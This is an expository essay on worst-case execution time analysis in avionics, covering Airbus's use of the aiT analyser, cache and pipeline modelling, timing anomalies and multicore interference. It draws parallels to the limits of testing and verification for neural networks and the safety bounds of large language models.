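# Worst-case timing analysis and what it teaches about bounding the behaviour of large learned models

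## What a worst-case guarantee is, in timing and in neural networks

Worst-case timing analysis is the branch of computer engineering that deals with the longest time a program can take. It matters most in real-time systems, such as those in aircraft, cars and medical devices, where a computer controls a physical process and a late answer can do as much damage as a wrong one. A real-time system is called hard if a missed deadline counts as a failure of the system, and soft if lateness only makes the service worse. Before a hard real-time system goes into use, someone has to show that its programs always finish on time, but its processors have far too many internal states to test them all.

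Developers of large neural networks have a similar problem. They want to promise that a network never produces a certain output, or produces it less than once in a billion uses, and they cannot try every input either. Timing engineers have decades of experience with proofs, statistics, and changing a system until a proof becomes possible. Whether that experience applies to neural networks depends first on what a worst-case guarantee is.

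### The longest run seen, the longest run possible, and the bound

The worst-case execution time (WCET) of a program is the longest time it can take on given hardware, over all inputs and all starting states. The starting state matters because a run on the same input can be faster if the data is already in the cache, a small fast memory close to the processor, than if the processor has to fetch it from slower memory. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean (2019), in *A Survey of Probabilistic Timing Analysis Techniques for Real-Time Systems*, therefore define the WCET over both the input and the hardware state, for a program that runs alone and without interruption. They add that at least one run must take that long, so the WCET is a fact about the program and not an estimate.

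Take a routine with invented figures. Over 10,000 test runs, its longest time is 8.1 milliseconds. Its WCET, which nobody knows, is 9.4. An analysis of the code gives an upper bound of 11.0. These numbers could not have come in any other order. The test runs are only some of the possible runs, so their maximum cannot exceed the maximum over all of them. A correct analysis covers every possible run, usually along with some that could never happen, so its result cannot fall below the true maximum:

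longest observed time ≤ WCET ≤ upper bound

The program can miss a 9-millisecond deadline even though it passes every test. It always meets a 10-millisecond deadline, but the analysis cannot prove that. *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, the standard survey of the field by Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, attributes the difficulty to the worst-case input, which is generally unknown and hard to derive. If engineers knew that input and the worst-case starting state, they could run the program once and time it.

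A bound is safe (or sound) if the true value never exceeds it, and tight if it lies close to the true value. For Davis and Cucu-Grosjean, "tight" means perhaps 10 to 20% above the real figure. Either property is easy to achieve alone. One hour is a safe bound for nearly any routine in a flight computer, but it is too loose to be useful. The longest observed time may be very close to the true worst case, but it falls below it. Industrial practitioners commonly add a margin, say 20%, to the longest observed time. For the routine above, that gives 9.7 milliseconds, which happens to exceed 9.4. But nothing in the measurements shows that it does, and the margin carries no guarantee.

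Safe bounds tend to be loose because the analysis discards information. Early methods took each instruction's time from the processor's manual and added the times up. On a modern processor, as Wilhelm and colleagues explain, an instruction's time can vary by several orders of magnitude depending on what ran before it, so a sum that ignores this history is imprecise. Current static analysis, which derives properties of a program without running it, tracks the possible states of the processor from one instruction to the next. Much of it uses abstract interpretation, a technique that computes with sets of states and may include impossible states but never omits possible ones.

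### Why no method bounds every program

No tool can calculate, for every program, a time by which the program must finish if it ever finishes. Anyone with such a tool could determine whether a program stops by running it for that long, because a program still running after that time would run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can settle this question, the halting problem, for all programs.

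Real-time engineers get around the theorem by writing programs in a restricted style. Every loop has a maximum number of iterations, and a function either never calls itself (recursion) or does so only to a fixed depth. This restricts what programmers can write, but it gives an analysis limits from which to calculate a worst-case time. For example, a loop over at most 64 sensor readings, each taking at most 50 processor cycles, takes at most 3,200 cycles plus those needed to run the loop itself.

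### What a neural network computes

A basic neural network is, by comparison, a very plain program. It consists of layers of nodes, and each node holds a number. To compute a node's value, the computer multiplies the values in the preceding layer by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. The one that matters most here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). If V stands for the list of values in a layer, W for the table of weights leading into it and B for its biases, then each hidden layer follows from the one before by

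Vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ).

Training consists in finding good weights. After that they stay put.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), a paper on proving properties of neural networks, uses a toy example with one input, two hidden nodes and one output. The weights into the hidden nodes are 1 and −1, as are the weights out of them, so the output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x for every x. To prove this, note that the second term is zero if x ≥ 0, and the first is zero if x < 0. These two cases cover infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing could do.

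The halting problem is no obstacle here, since a network of this sort has no loops and always finishes after the same number of steps. The difficulty is the number of cases. Every ReLU is either on or off, so a network with n of them can require up to 2ⁿ cases. Katz and colleagues show that checking even simple properties is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every instance.

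A large language model puts a much bigger network inside a loop. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The network takes the text so far and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The computer then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities, and appends it to the text. The network runs again on the longer text, and the loop continues until the model draws a special end marker or the reply reaches a length limit. This limit has the same role as a loop bound in flight software, and it makes the set of possible replies finite.

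The number of possible replies is finite but very large. Even with a modest vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, there are more than 10⁴⁶⁸ possible sequences of a hundred tokens. The probability of any single reply is easy to compute by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The exact probability of a harmful reply is the sum of these products over all harmful replies, but there are too many to list. Summing over only the harmful replies found by a search gives a lower bound, just as the longest observed time is a lower bound on the WCET.

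Sampling also means that the same prompt can get a good reply one time and a bad one the next. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes tests that repeatedly gave models the same prompts with fixed settings. Some failures turned up in every configuration, and testing each prompt only once or a few times made the failure rate look much too low.

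### Three kinds of claim

"Guaranteed" can mean different things. In its strictest sense, it means that the output has a stated property for every input in a stated set. A safe timing bound is a guarantee of this kind, and the short proof that the toy network returns its input establishes another. Such a guarantee holds however often an input occurs and whether or not an attacker chose it. But Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a proof covers a formal description of a product and its environment, and the product itself may differ from that description. The proof can also contain errors, whether made by people or by proof software.

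A weaker promise is that a behaviour has at most a stated probability under a stated input distribution, meaning the assumed frequencies with which different inputs occur in use. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, write the probability in question as

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D,

where M is the model, C is a yes-or-no test of its output and D is the input distribution. The number belongs to M and D together. Change D and it can change completely, and Wu and Hilton give jailbreaks as an example, prompts that people design to get round a model's safety training and that make very rare inputs common. With language models chance enters twice, once in which prompt arrives and once in which tokens the computer draws. Nazeri and colleagues hold the prompt fixed and look only at the draw.

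Since testers see only a sample, a bound on such a probability usually comes with a confidence level. A 95% bound comes from a procedure that gives a true bound at least 95% of the time. An estimate without a confidence level is a best guess, which may be too high or too low.

A forecast, by contrast, fits a curve to past observations and extends it beyond them. Timing engineers do this with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Software engineers have done it with "reliability growth models", which predict a program's failure rate from how that rate fell as programmers removed bugs. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, work through an example from an earlier experiment. The program failed on 98% of inputs after the removal of one bug and on 0.077% after the removal of six. Plotted on a logarithmic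 scale against the number of bugs removed, the failure rates lie roughly on a straight line. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second, and may fail with a probability of only one in a billion per ten-hour flight, needs a failure rate of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The extended line reaches that rate after the removal of 23 bugs.

So the prediction extrapolates from six data points, which span three orders of magnitude, to a value about eleven orders further down. The line may be straight all the way, but the data cannot show that it is. Nobody can check by testing either, because under the model the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

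### How far testing reaches

Testing without extrapolation leads to a probability claim, and the arithmetic is short. Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. Then N trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, and so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Doctors know the formula as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, and said it works well for more than 30 patients. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to safety tests of AI models. If a model gives no harmful reply to 520 prompts, the size of the widely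 used AdvBench test set, the upper bound on its rate of harmful replies is 0.57%, or about one in 174. With 2,100 prompts, the bound is 0.14%.

Under the rule, a bound of one in a billion requires three billion trials without a failure, which would take 95 years at one trial a second.

Civil aviation requires fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, this gives a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure in a given critical system, and each aircraft has many such systems. Scale is also a problem for language models. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure probability by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. At a billion queries a day, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per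 query still means about one failure a day.

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot show that software meets a one-in-a-billion failure target. Butler and Finelli calculate that a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. A tester with one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see it fail once, and a tester with 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which evidence updates a prior belief. If an observer starts out knowing nothing and sees a program run for t hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failure is one half. The observer must therefore see a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more. An observer who tests for only a thousand hours can conclude that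 the median time to failure is a million hours only by more or less believing it from the start.

One way around the problem is redundancy. If two separately written programs each fail on one input in 100,000, and fail independently, both fail on one in ten billion. In experiments, however, separately written programs failed together much more often than independence would imply, because some inputs are harder than others and different teams tend to make mistakes on the same ones. Another way is to test faster, and testing speed has improved. Wu and Hilton ran small language models, of one to four layers, on 2³² (more than four billion) random inputs from each input distribution, and looked at a single output token each time. If a token never appears in that many trials, the rule of three puts its probability below one in a billion.

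So the limit depends on how much testing is practical, and it can change. Looking back at their argument after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stressed that they had never set a fixed numerical limit. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. But they wrote that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the program that marks the answers can be trusted. Those doubts seem likely to be more serious for language models, where the marker must decide whether a page of prose is harmful, than for a system with a numerical specification.

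The rule of three also assumes that trials are independent, and test prompts often are not. They often come in families written from one template, and a model that handles one member well will probably handle the others. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts are then equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the bound rises, very roughly, from 0.57% to 2%.

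A change in the inputs does more harm than that. Suppose a model fails only on a type of prompt that almost never occurs in the test but makes up most of what users send. The model passes the test but fails most of the time in use. Kaur notes that without some assumption linking the test to real use, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

The same four questions therefore apply to any guarantee, whether about a program or a network: what does it bound, over which inputs, under which assumptions, and how could it be wrong? A static timing bound limits the running time over every input and starting state, assuming that the loop limits and the model of the processor are correct, and it fails if either is wrong. The bound from the 520 clean prompts limits the rate of harmful replies over prompts drawn in the same way as those in the test, assuming that the trials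 are independent and the marking is reliable. It can be wrong even if every assumption holds, because up to one time in twenty a lucky sample makes the rate look lower than it is.

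## How Airbus bounded the running time of its flight software

Airbus used to bound the running time of its flight software by measuring small pieces of code and adding up the results. This method stopped working when Airbus chose a more complex processor, the PowerPC MPC755, for the A380. *Computing the Worst Case Execution Time of an Avionics Program* (Souyris, Le Pavec et al., 2005) describes the problem for two safety-critical programs and Airbus's move to aiT, a static analyser from the German company AbsInt. Most of its authors worked for Airbus, and one worked for AbsInt. *Real Time Spent on Real Time* (Wilhelm, 2020) gives the developers' account. Wilhelm led the research behind aiT, co-founded AbsInt and is also the first author of the survey cited earlier.

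### Adding up measured pieces

The first program consists of 24 tasks, pieces of code that run from start to finish without interruption. A clock starts the tasks in order, from 1 to 24, and repeats the cycle until someone switches off the aircraft's power. Each task has to finish before the clock starts the next one, so Airbus must show that the WCET of every task is shorter than the clock's period.

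A code generator writes most of this program from diagrams. It assembles the code from a fairly small set of snippets, such as logical operators, additions and digital filters. All the loops and branches are inside the snippets. Airbus's engineers ran each snippet under the worst possible starting conditions, recorded how long it took, and added up the times.

The second program works like an interpreter. A loop reads an operation and its parameters from a table, calls the routine for that operation, then moves to the next entry. The 256 configuration tables cover different tasks and different computers in the aircraft. They shorten development because engineers can change a table without changing the code. For this program, the engineers added up the measured times of the operations in the table.

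On older processors, an engineer could find the worst starting conditions for a snippet and argue informally that the total was a safe bound. On the MPC755, a snippet's time depends far more on what ran before it, because the processor has caches, predicts branches and runs some instructions out of order. The memory chips also respond faster if the program returns to the region it used last. Memory refreshes and an input/output controller delay the processor at times unrelated to the program.

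Nobody could now be sure that they had found the worst starting conditions, or that the sum was still safe. Even a safe sum would have been too high to use. Suppose, with invented figures, that a routine takes 240 processor cycles if its instructions have to come from main memory and 40 if they are already in the cache. A table that calls it 50 times in a row needs 240 + 49 × 40 = 2,200 cycles. But an engineer who measures the routine on its own has to assume the slow case for every call, which gives 50 × 240 = 12,000 cycles. The simple sum ignores the order of the entries in the table, which determines when the routine is already in the cache.

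### From machine code to ranges of values

aiT works on the executable, the file of machine instructions that the processor runs, because the source code does not show where the compiler has put instructions and data in memory. The tool first decodes the instructions and works out which can follow which. The result is a control-flow graph. Its nodes are basic blocks, runs of instructions with no branch in the middle, and its arrows are the possible steps from one block to another. The hard part is a jump whose target the program calculates as it runs. For some of these, an engineer has to list the possible targets.

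The next step, value analysis, calculates what numbers the processor's registers (its small internal stores) can hold at each point in the program. It covers all runs at once by using a range in place of each number, as Heckmann and Ferdinand (2005) explain in *Verifying Safety-Critical Timing and Memory-Usage Properties of Embedded Software by Abstract Interpretation*. For example, a program might read entry i of a table that starts at address 1,000 and has four bytes per entry. If i can be anything from 0 to 63, the entry starts somewhere between addresses 1,000 and 1,252.

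When two paths lead to the same point in a program, the analysis has to combine its results for each. If x is 3 after one branch and 10 after the other, the combined range is 3 to 10, which includes six whole numbers that x never equals. If the next piece of code runs only when x is above 20, the analysis can rule it out and exclude its time from the bound. If that code runs only when x is 5, the analysis has to keep it, although the program never reaches it. Abstract interpretation loses precision this way but stays safe, because every rule for carrying out an instruction on ranges or combining ranges covers all the values that could really occur, so the final result covers them too.

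Ranges also lose the relationships between values. If x lies between 0 and 10 and y is a copy of x, then y − x is always zero, but arithmetic on the two ranges gives anything from −10 to 10. Heckmann and Ferdinand list more elaborate analyses that record equalities and differences between values. The simplest form of bound propagation, which passes ranges through the layers of a neural network, has the same weakness.

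The ranges also help to limit loops. If a counter starts at zero, goes up by one each time, and stops at a value no greater than 64, the loop runs at most 64 times. aiT finds such limits for simple loops. For other loops, an engineer must write an annotation, which is a statement about the program that the tool takes as true.

The Airbus programs needed many annotations. The first program looks up sines and cosines in a table, at a position calculated from a floating-point number. aiT did not analyse floating-point arithmetic, so it could not bound the position, and an engineer had to supply the address range of the table. Another family of operators stores one value per task in an array and then moves an index along it. The clock drives that index, rather than a loop in the code, so aiT could not find its range either. A handful of annotations would have been enough, but the code generator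 copied the full text of each operator to every place that uses it. Each copy needed its own annotation, and Airbus wrote a second generator to produce them.

For the second program, Airbus translated megabytes of configuration tables into annotations so that aiT could follow the parameters into the routines. Engineers still had to state some limits themselves, such as those on input data, data left over from earlier tasks, and data from other devices.

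### What is certain to be in the cache

Once aiT has the addresses, it can work out which memory accesses will be hits, meaning that their data is in the cache. Any other access is a miss. *A Survey on Static Cache Analysis for Real-Time Systems* (Lv, Guan and colleagues, 2016) reports that a hit in the fastest cache takes one or two cycles, while an access to main memory takes hundreds.

A cache can be in far too many states to follow each one. In the 1990s, Christian Ferdinand, then a doctoral student of Wilhelm's, found a much shorter way to describe them. His description lists the memory blocks certain to be in the cache, each with a maximum age. It suits a cache with a "least recently used" (LRU) policy, which makes room by removing the block that has gone unused the longest.

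In an LRU cache with room for two blocks, the most recently used block has age 0 and the other has age 1. In this example, a program accesses block a, which then has age 0 whatever the cache held before. The program then reaches a branch. On one path it accesses b, so b has age 0 and a has age 1. On the other path it accesses nothing, so a still has age 0. Where the paths meet, the analysis keeps only the blocks that are certain to be in the cache on both, and gives each the higher of its two ages. It therefore keeps a, with age 1, so if the program accesses a next, the access is a hit on every run.

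If the first path instead accesses b and then c, c pushes a out, because the cache has room for only two blocks. The second path still leaves a in the cache, but no block is certain to be there on both paths, so the list is empty. The analysis therefore has to allow for a miss on the next access to a, even though that access will be a hit whenever the program has taken the second path.

Wilhelm describes the general principle in terms of "timing accidents", events such as cache misses that make an instruction slower than its fastest possible time. A safe analysis must assume that every accident happens until it has proved otherwise. Each proof that an accident cannot happen lowers the bound by the time that accident would have added, so an analysis that proves too little gives a bound that is too high but still safe. But starting from the local worst cases and subtracting is unsafe on processors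 with timing anomalies, where a cache hit can make the whole program slower than a miss would, so the analysis may have to follow both the hit and the miss.

A loop's instructions often have to come from main memory on the first iteration and are in the cache after that. An analysis that treats all iterations alike has to assume the slow time for each. Wilhelm and colleagues give the example of a loop of 100 iterations in which one takes the full time and the others take half. The loop needs the equivalent of 50.5 full iterations, but the bound allows for 100. aiT can reduce this overestimate by analysing the same code separately for different contexts, such as the first iteration and the later ones.

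Most commercial processors do not have LRU caches, because these need more complicated circuits. The MPC755's cache only approximates LRU, which makes it harder to predict. The cache of the Motorola ColdFire, which Airbus used in the A340, was harder still to predict. A single counter for the whole cache determines where the next block goes, and the analysis could predict only a quarter of the cache's capacity.

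### The pipeline

A pipeline works on several instructions at once, each at a different stage, as on an assembly line. An instruction may have to wait for a result from the one before it or for data from memory, and the bound has to include that wait unless the analysis can rule it out. Most pipelines have no short description like the list of cached blocks, so aiT keeps a set of possible pipeline states at each point in the program and updates them all, which takes a lot of computation. The result is an upper bound, in cycles, for every basic block.

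Wilhelm's group found pipelines harder to model than the cache, which they had expected to be the difficult part. Pipelines were also more varied and badly documented. Airbus then pointed out that the analysis also had to account for system controllers, which connect the processor to memory and other devices. A crude model of the controller can lose ten times as much precision as a crude model of the pipeline.

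Years later the group designed a processor pipeline to suit the analysis. It handles instructions strictly in order and can be described briefly. It ran 6 to 7% slower than an ordinary in-order pipeline, but it made the analysis about ten times as efficient.

### The longest path

The last phase searches for the path through the graph with the largest total time. A loop with two branches and ten iterations has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths, and a real task has far too many to list. aiT therefore considers only how many times each block runs, not the order. This turns the search into an integer linear program, the problem of finding whole numbers that maximize a weighted sum while satisfying linear equations and inequalities.

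Suppose that a small task has an entry block of 5 cycles, a loop header of 2 cycles that checks whether to continue, a loop body that takes either 8 or 20 cycles depending on a branch, and an exit block of 3 cycles. The loop runs at most ten times. If each x is the number of times that a block runs, the problem is to maximise

5·x(entry) + 2·x(header) + 8·x(fast) + 20·x(slow) + 3·x(exit)

under the constraints

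x(entry) = x(exit) = 1

x(header) = x(entry) + x(fast) + x(slow)

x(fast) + x(slow) ≤ 10.

The program reaches the header once from the entry block and once after each iteration, which gives the second constraint. With ten iterations the header runs 11 times, the last time only to end the loop. The sum is largest if every iteration takes the slow branch:

5 + 11 × 2 + 10 × 20 + 3 = 230 cycles.

Perhaps the slow branch handles a kind of message that arrives at most three times per task. An engineer can then add the constraint x(slow) ≤ 3, and the bound falls to

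5 + 11 × 2 + 3 × 20 + 7 × 8 + 3 = 146 cycles.

Integer linear programs can take very long to solve. Wilhelm and colleagues point out that timing analysts need the best solution, while people in many other fields settle for a good one. The best solution is the longest path, and anything shorter may be an underestimate. Analysts can accept some pessimism in the block times. aiT calculates these before it looks for the path, so the total may combine worst cases that never occur in the same run. Lv and colleagues consider this pessimism acceptable because the analysis is much faster.

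### How close the bounds came

Airbus kept the running times confidential, but Souyris and colleagues published some ratios. aiT's bound for a task was typically about 25% above the measured time in the first program and about 50% above it in the second. The old method gave much higher figures for both programs, and Souyris and colleagues call its figures for the first program useless. aiT's bounds for the second program were compatible with that program's deadlines.

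The measurements probably fell short of the WCET, so aiT's overestimate is probably smaller than the 25% gap. Each measured run starts from one state of the cache, pipeline and memory, and the delays from memory refresh occur at arbitrary points. To observe the WCET, engineers would have to produce the worst input, the worst starting state and the worst-timed delays in the same run. Souyris and colleagues think this difficulty explains at least part of the larger gap in the second program. The starting state alone can have a large effect. Wilhelm reports a result by Jan Reineke, another former student, showing that in several kinds of cache other than LRU, the extra misses from an unlucky starting state can keep accumulating for as long as the program runs.

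An earlier trial on the ColdFire had also gone well. Airbus supplied 12 tasks from the A340, each with several million instructions. The bounds were roughly 15% above the longest observed times, about halfway between those times and Airbus's own bounds, which it got by adding a safety margin to measurements.

The analysis took a lot of computing for its day. The 256 tasks in the second program needed an average of 12 hours each on a Pentium 4, or about 128 days in total on one machine. But the tasks were independent, so Airbus spread them over many computers. Memory was a bigger worry, because some tasks came close to the machines' 3-gigabyte limit. Wilhelm estimates that the first usable version of the tool took about 14 person-years of work.

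### What the guarantee rests on

For each task, aiT's bound covers all inputs within the stated ranges and all starting states, but it depends on a model of the hardware. Chip makers seldom publish enough detail to confirm that such a model is accurate. Wilhelm and colleagues describe two ways to check it: engineers can compare measured times with the predicted bounds, or they can record the processor's behaviour, as far as it is visible from outside, and see whether the model allows that sequence of events. Airbus proposed the second kind of check, using a logic analyser attached to the hardware. These checks can expose errors in the model but cannot prove it correct, so confidence in the bound depends partly on tests of the processor. Neural networks are easier to model accurately because the weights and the formula for each layer describe the network completely, apart from rounding in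 the computer's arithmetic.

A wrong annotation can make the bound unsafe, just as a wrong model can. If the slow branch in the example can occur four times, the true worst case is 158 cycles, so the bound of 146 is unsafe even though the arithmetic is correct. Souyris and colleagues therefore made the annotations a separate item in their plan for validating the results.

The theory can be wrong as well. Wilhelm's group once published a method for showing that a block of memory causes at most one cache miss per run. Wilhelm writes that it was "too beautiful to be correct". The method ignored the limited size of the cache, so it could count more blocks as present than would fit. Other researchers later corrected it, and AbsInt had never built it into its tools.

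An analyser can have bugs even if the theory behind it is correct, and Souyris and colleagues accept that nobody can formally assess whether aiT is sound. The aviation industry deals with this through tool qualification. Under DO-178B, then the standard for aircraft software, a company that relied on a verification tool had to supply evidence that the tool worked. In practice this was a record of past use and a set of tests, and the company had to qualify the tool separately for each avionics program.

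The current procedure is much the same. AbsInt's *Qualification Support Kit* (2025) helps customers qualify aiT under DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B, or under similar standards for cars, railways and medical devices. It lists what the tool must do and the conditions under which its results are valid, including unsupported hardware options and code constructs. Each requirement has test cases that the customer can run automatically, and further documents describe how AbsInt develops the tool. So regulators accept the analyser largely on the basis of tests, even though its purpose is to replace tests of the flight software. Relying on tests makes more sense for the analyser than for the flight software, because the same analyser serves many programs and its tests have known right answers, whereas nobody knows the true WCET of a flight program.

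Finally, the method needs suitable code. In a workshop talk, *WCET Computation of Safety-Critical Avionics Programs*, Souyris (2010) said that no technique for computing the WCET is enough unless engineers also design the hardware and software to be as deterministic as possible. Airbus had always done this for flight control. The flight-control tasks run without interruption, which the basic cache analysis assumes. In the first program the loops and branches stay inside small operators, and in the second the tables determine most of them. Ordinary training gives a neural network no comparable structure. Souyris was open to other methods for less critical avionics, where a rare delay does little harm.

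### Which processors get a guarantee

AbsInt, which sells aiT, reports that Airbus's Toulouse plant has relied on the tool for twenty years, including for the A380's flight control software. According to AbsInt's *Success stories*, Airbus uses the results in its case for certification up to Level A, the strictest level of DO-178B. Wilhelm adds that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has accepted aiT for several time-critical systems on Airbus aircraft. Wilhelm had less success with Airbus's main competitor, and writes that the authority responsible for that company's aircraft does not seem to require a sound method.

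AbsInt now sells different tools for different processors. In *Software Integrity for Safety-Critical Applications*, a presentation by a member of the company, Kästner (2025) offers aiT for "timing-predictable" processors, most of them designed for cars, industrial machinery and other embedded uses. For other processors, the company sells TimeWeaver, which analyses values and paths statically but takes the times from measurements on the real hardware. Kästner calls its result an estimate. Its targets include the ARM Cortex-A53 and A72, which are common in phones and small computers. A third tool, TimingProfiler, uses generic processor models. Since AbsInt's *a³ release 25.04*, from April 2025, it has used them for every type of processor. This makes it faster, but it also gives only estimates. aiT keeps a detailed model of each processor because it has to provide strict guarantees.

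Those models also make the guarantee expensive. Wilhelm found that hardly any two potential customers used the same hardware configuration, and that companies chose a processor without asking whether anyone could analyse it. Building a model for a new and complex processor took a lot of work, and the price put customers off. Some bought a cheaper measurement-based tool, which let them show they had done something about the problem.

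## Timing anomalies and interference between processor cores

A detailed processor model takes a lot of effort to build, and using it takes a lot of computation, partly because of timing anomalies. In a timing anomaly, a locally faster event, such as a cache hit, slows down the whole program. On chips with several cores, programs on different cores can also delay each other, even if they exchange no data.

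### When a cache hit costs more than a miss

The Motorola ColdFire 5307 predicts branches. It often reaches a branch before it has finished calculating the condition that determines which way the program goes, so it starts fetching instructions from the more likely side. Wilhelm and colleagues describe what can happen when the prediction is wrong.

If the first instruction on the wrong side of the branch is in the cache, the processor gets it quickly and goes on to fetch others, which push out blocks that the program still needs. Once the processor has evaluated the condition, it has to discard the wrong instructions, switch to the other side, and later reload the lost blocks. If the first instruction is not in the cache, the processor has to wait for main memory. By then it has evaluated the condition, so it never makes the fetches that would have pushed out those blocks.

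In an invented example, every cache miss adds 30 cycles. If the first instruction fetched after a wrong prediction misses the cache, the program is delayed by 30 cycles. If it hits, the processor fetches more instructions, which push two useful blocks out of the cache, and reloading them takes 60 cycles. Reineke, Wachter and colleagues point out in *A Definition and Classification of Timing Anomalies* that a hit can cause a longer delay than a miss even if the analysis knows that the prediction is wrong. The analysis still has to determine whether the first fetch is a hit.

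The ColdFire's cache can also cause anomalies, because a single counter determines where the next block goes. A miss can leave the cache in a different state from a hit, and the rest of the program may run faster from that state.

The ColdFire has a simple pipeline that handles instructions in order. The early researchers Thomas Lundqvist and Jakob Engblom had claimed that such processors could not have timing anomalies, but Lundqvist later corrected the claim in his doctoral thesis.

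### Faster parts, slower whole

Anomalies also occur without branch prediction. In the 1960s, the mathematician Ronald Graham studied groups of machines in which each free machine takes the next job that is ready. He found that a batch of jobs can finish later if the jobs are shorter, if fewer of them have to wait for others, or if there are more machines.

Inside a processor, the jobs are parts of instructions and the machines are the units that carry them out. This example has four operations, again with invented times. A runs on unit 1. B needs A's result and takes 4 cycles on unit 2. C also runs on unit 2, where it takes 3 cycles, and its data arrives at cycle 3. D needs C's result and takes 5 cycles on unit 1.

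| Operation | Runs from–to if A takes 4 cycles | Runs from–to if A takes 2 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| A (unit 1) | 0–4 | 0–2 |
| B (unit 2, after A) | 6–10 | 2–6 |
| C (unit 2, from cycle 3) | 3–6 | 6–9 |
| D (unit 1, after C) | 6–11 | 9–14 |
| All finished | 11 | 14 |

If A is slow, C gets unit 2 before B does, and D can start early. If A finishes two cycles sooner, B gets unit 2 first and delays C, which delays D, so the whole schedule takes three cycles longer.

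Graham also calculated how bad the effect can get, but only for identical machines. A processor's units differ, and researchers are still working on scheduling for machines of different types, a recent example being *A Timing-Anomaly Free Dynamic Scheduling on Heterogeneous Systems* (2026).

### Domino effects

A difference in the hardware's starting state usually fades as a program runs. A domino effect occurs when the difference never fades. Reineke found this in some caches, where extra misses can keep accumulating.

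A loop reads blocks c, a and b in turn through a first-in, first-out (FIFO) cache, which always removes the block that arrived first. The cache has room for two blocks and already contains a and b. If b arrived before a, then c replaces b, and the access to a is a hit. Next b replaces a, and the access to c is a hit. Then a replaces c, the access to b is a hit, and the cache is back in its starting state, so half of all accesses are hits. But if a arrived before b, c replaces a just before the loop reads a. Then a replaces b, b replaces c, and the cache is back in its starting state, so every access is a miss.

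Both runs start with the same two blocks in the cache. After a million iterations, one has had 1.5 million misses and the other 3 million. The difference grows with the number of iterations, so an engineer cannot account for it by adding a fixed allowance for an unfavourable starting state.

An LRU cache does not have this problem. After a program uses eight different blocks, an eight-block LRU cache contains exactly those blocks, whatever it held before. The A380's processor uses an approximate version of LRU. *Timing predictability of cache replacement policies* (Reineke, Grund and colleagues, 2007) shows that, with this version, some sequences of accesses never bring caches that started in different states to the same state. The ARM9 and ARM11 used FIFO replacement.

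### Why the worst cases do not add up

Because of timing anomalies, an analysis has to follow both the hit and the miss for every cache access it cannot classify. Twenty such accesses in a row can lead to 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations, although some may end in the same state.

Measuring from a single starting state assumed to be the worst, as Airbus once did with its snippets, is also unsafe, because even an empty cache is not always the worst. A safe analysis therefore starts with an unknown state, which stands for every possible state.

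A related effect is amplification, in which a local delay causes a larger delay overall. Reineke, Wachter and colleagues left it out of their definition because an analysis that follows the slow case through the pipeline will find the larger delay too. *Revisiting Timing Anomalies in Predictable In-Order Pipelines* (Rouizi, Asavoae and colleagues, 2025) includes it because engineers often analyse parts of a system separately and add up the results. For example, they may calculate a task's time without interruptions, then add a penalty for each cache block that an interruption removes. If the pipeline amplifies delays, the sum can be too low.

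### Several cores, one memory

A core is a part of a chip that can run a program by itself. The cores on one chip usually share main memory and the bus that leads to it, and often a large cache. If two cores need the memory at the same time, one has to wait. A program on one core can also push data that another core is using out of the shared cache.

We can account for these delays by adding them to the time the program takes when it runs alone, provided that a wait never delays the program by more than the length of the wait. Suppose that a task takes at most 10,000 cycles alone and makes at most 200 memory accesses. Four cores take turns on the bus, and each access occupies it for 10 cycles. An access then waits for at most three others, or 30 cycles, so the waits total at most 6,000 cycles and the bound is 16,000. With amplification, however, a 30-cycle wait may delay the program by more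 than 30 cycles, and with a domino effect there may be no limit to the extra time.

Alex Lim, an engineer at the software tool company TASKING, reports in Electronic Design's *Don't Do It* (2026) that running times in real systems sometimes rise by 40% or more when tasks compete for the shared cache and main memory. This happens when several tasks each use more data than fits in the small cache next to their core. Lim names neither the chip nor the tasks, so the figure gives only a rough idea of the problem and is not an upper limit.

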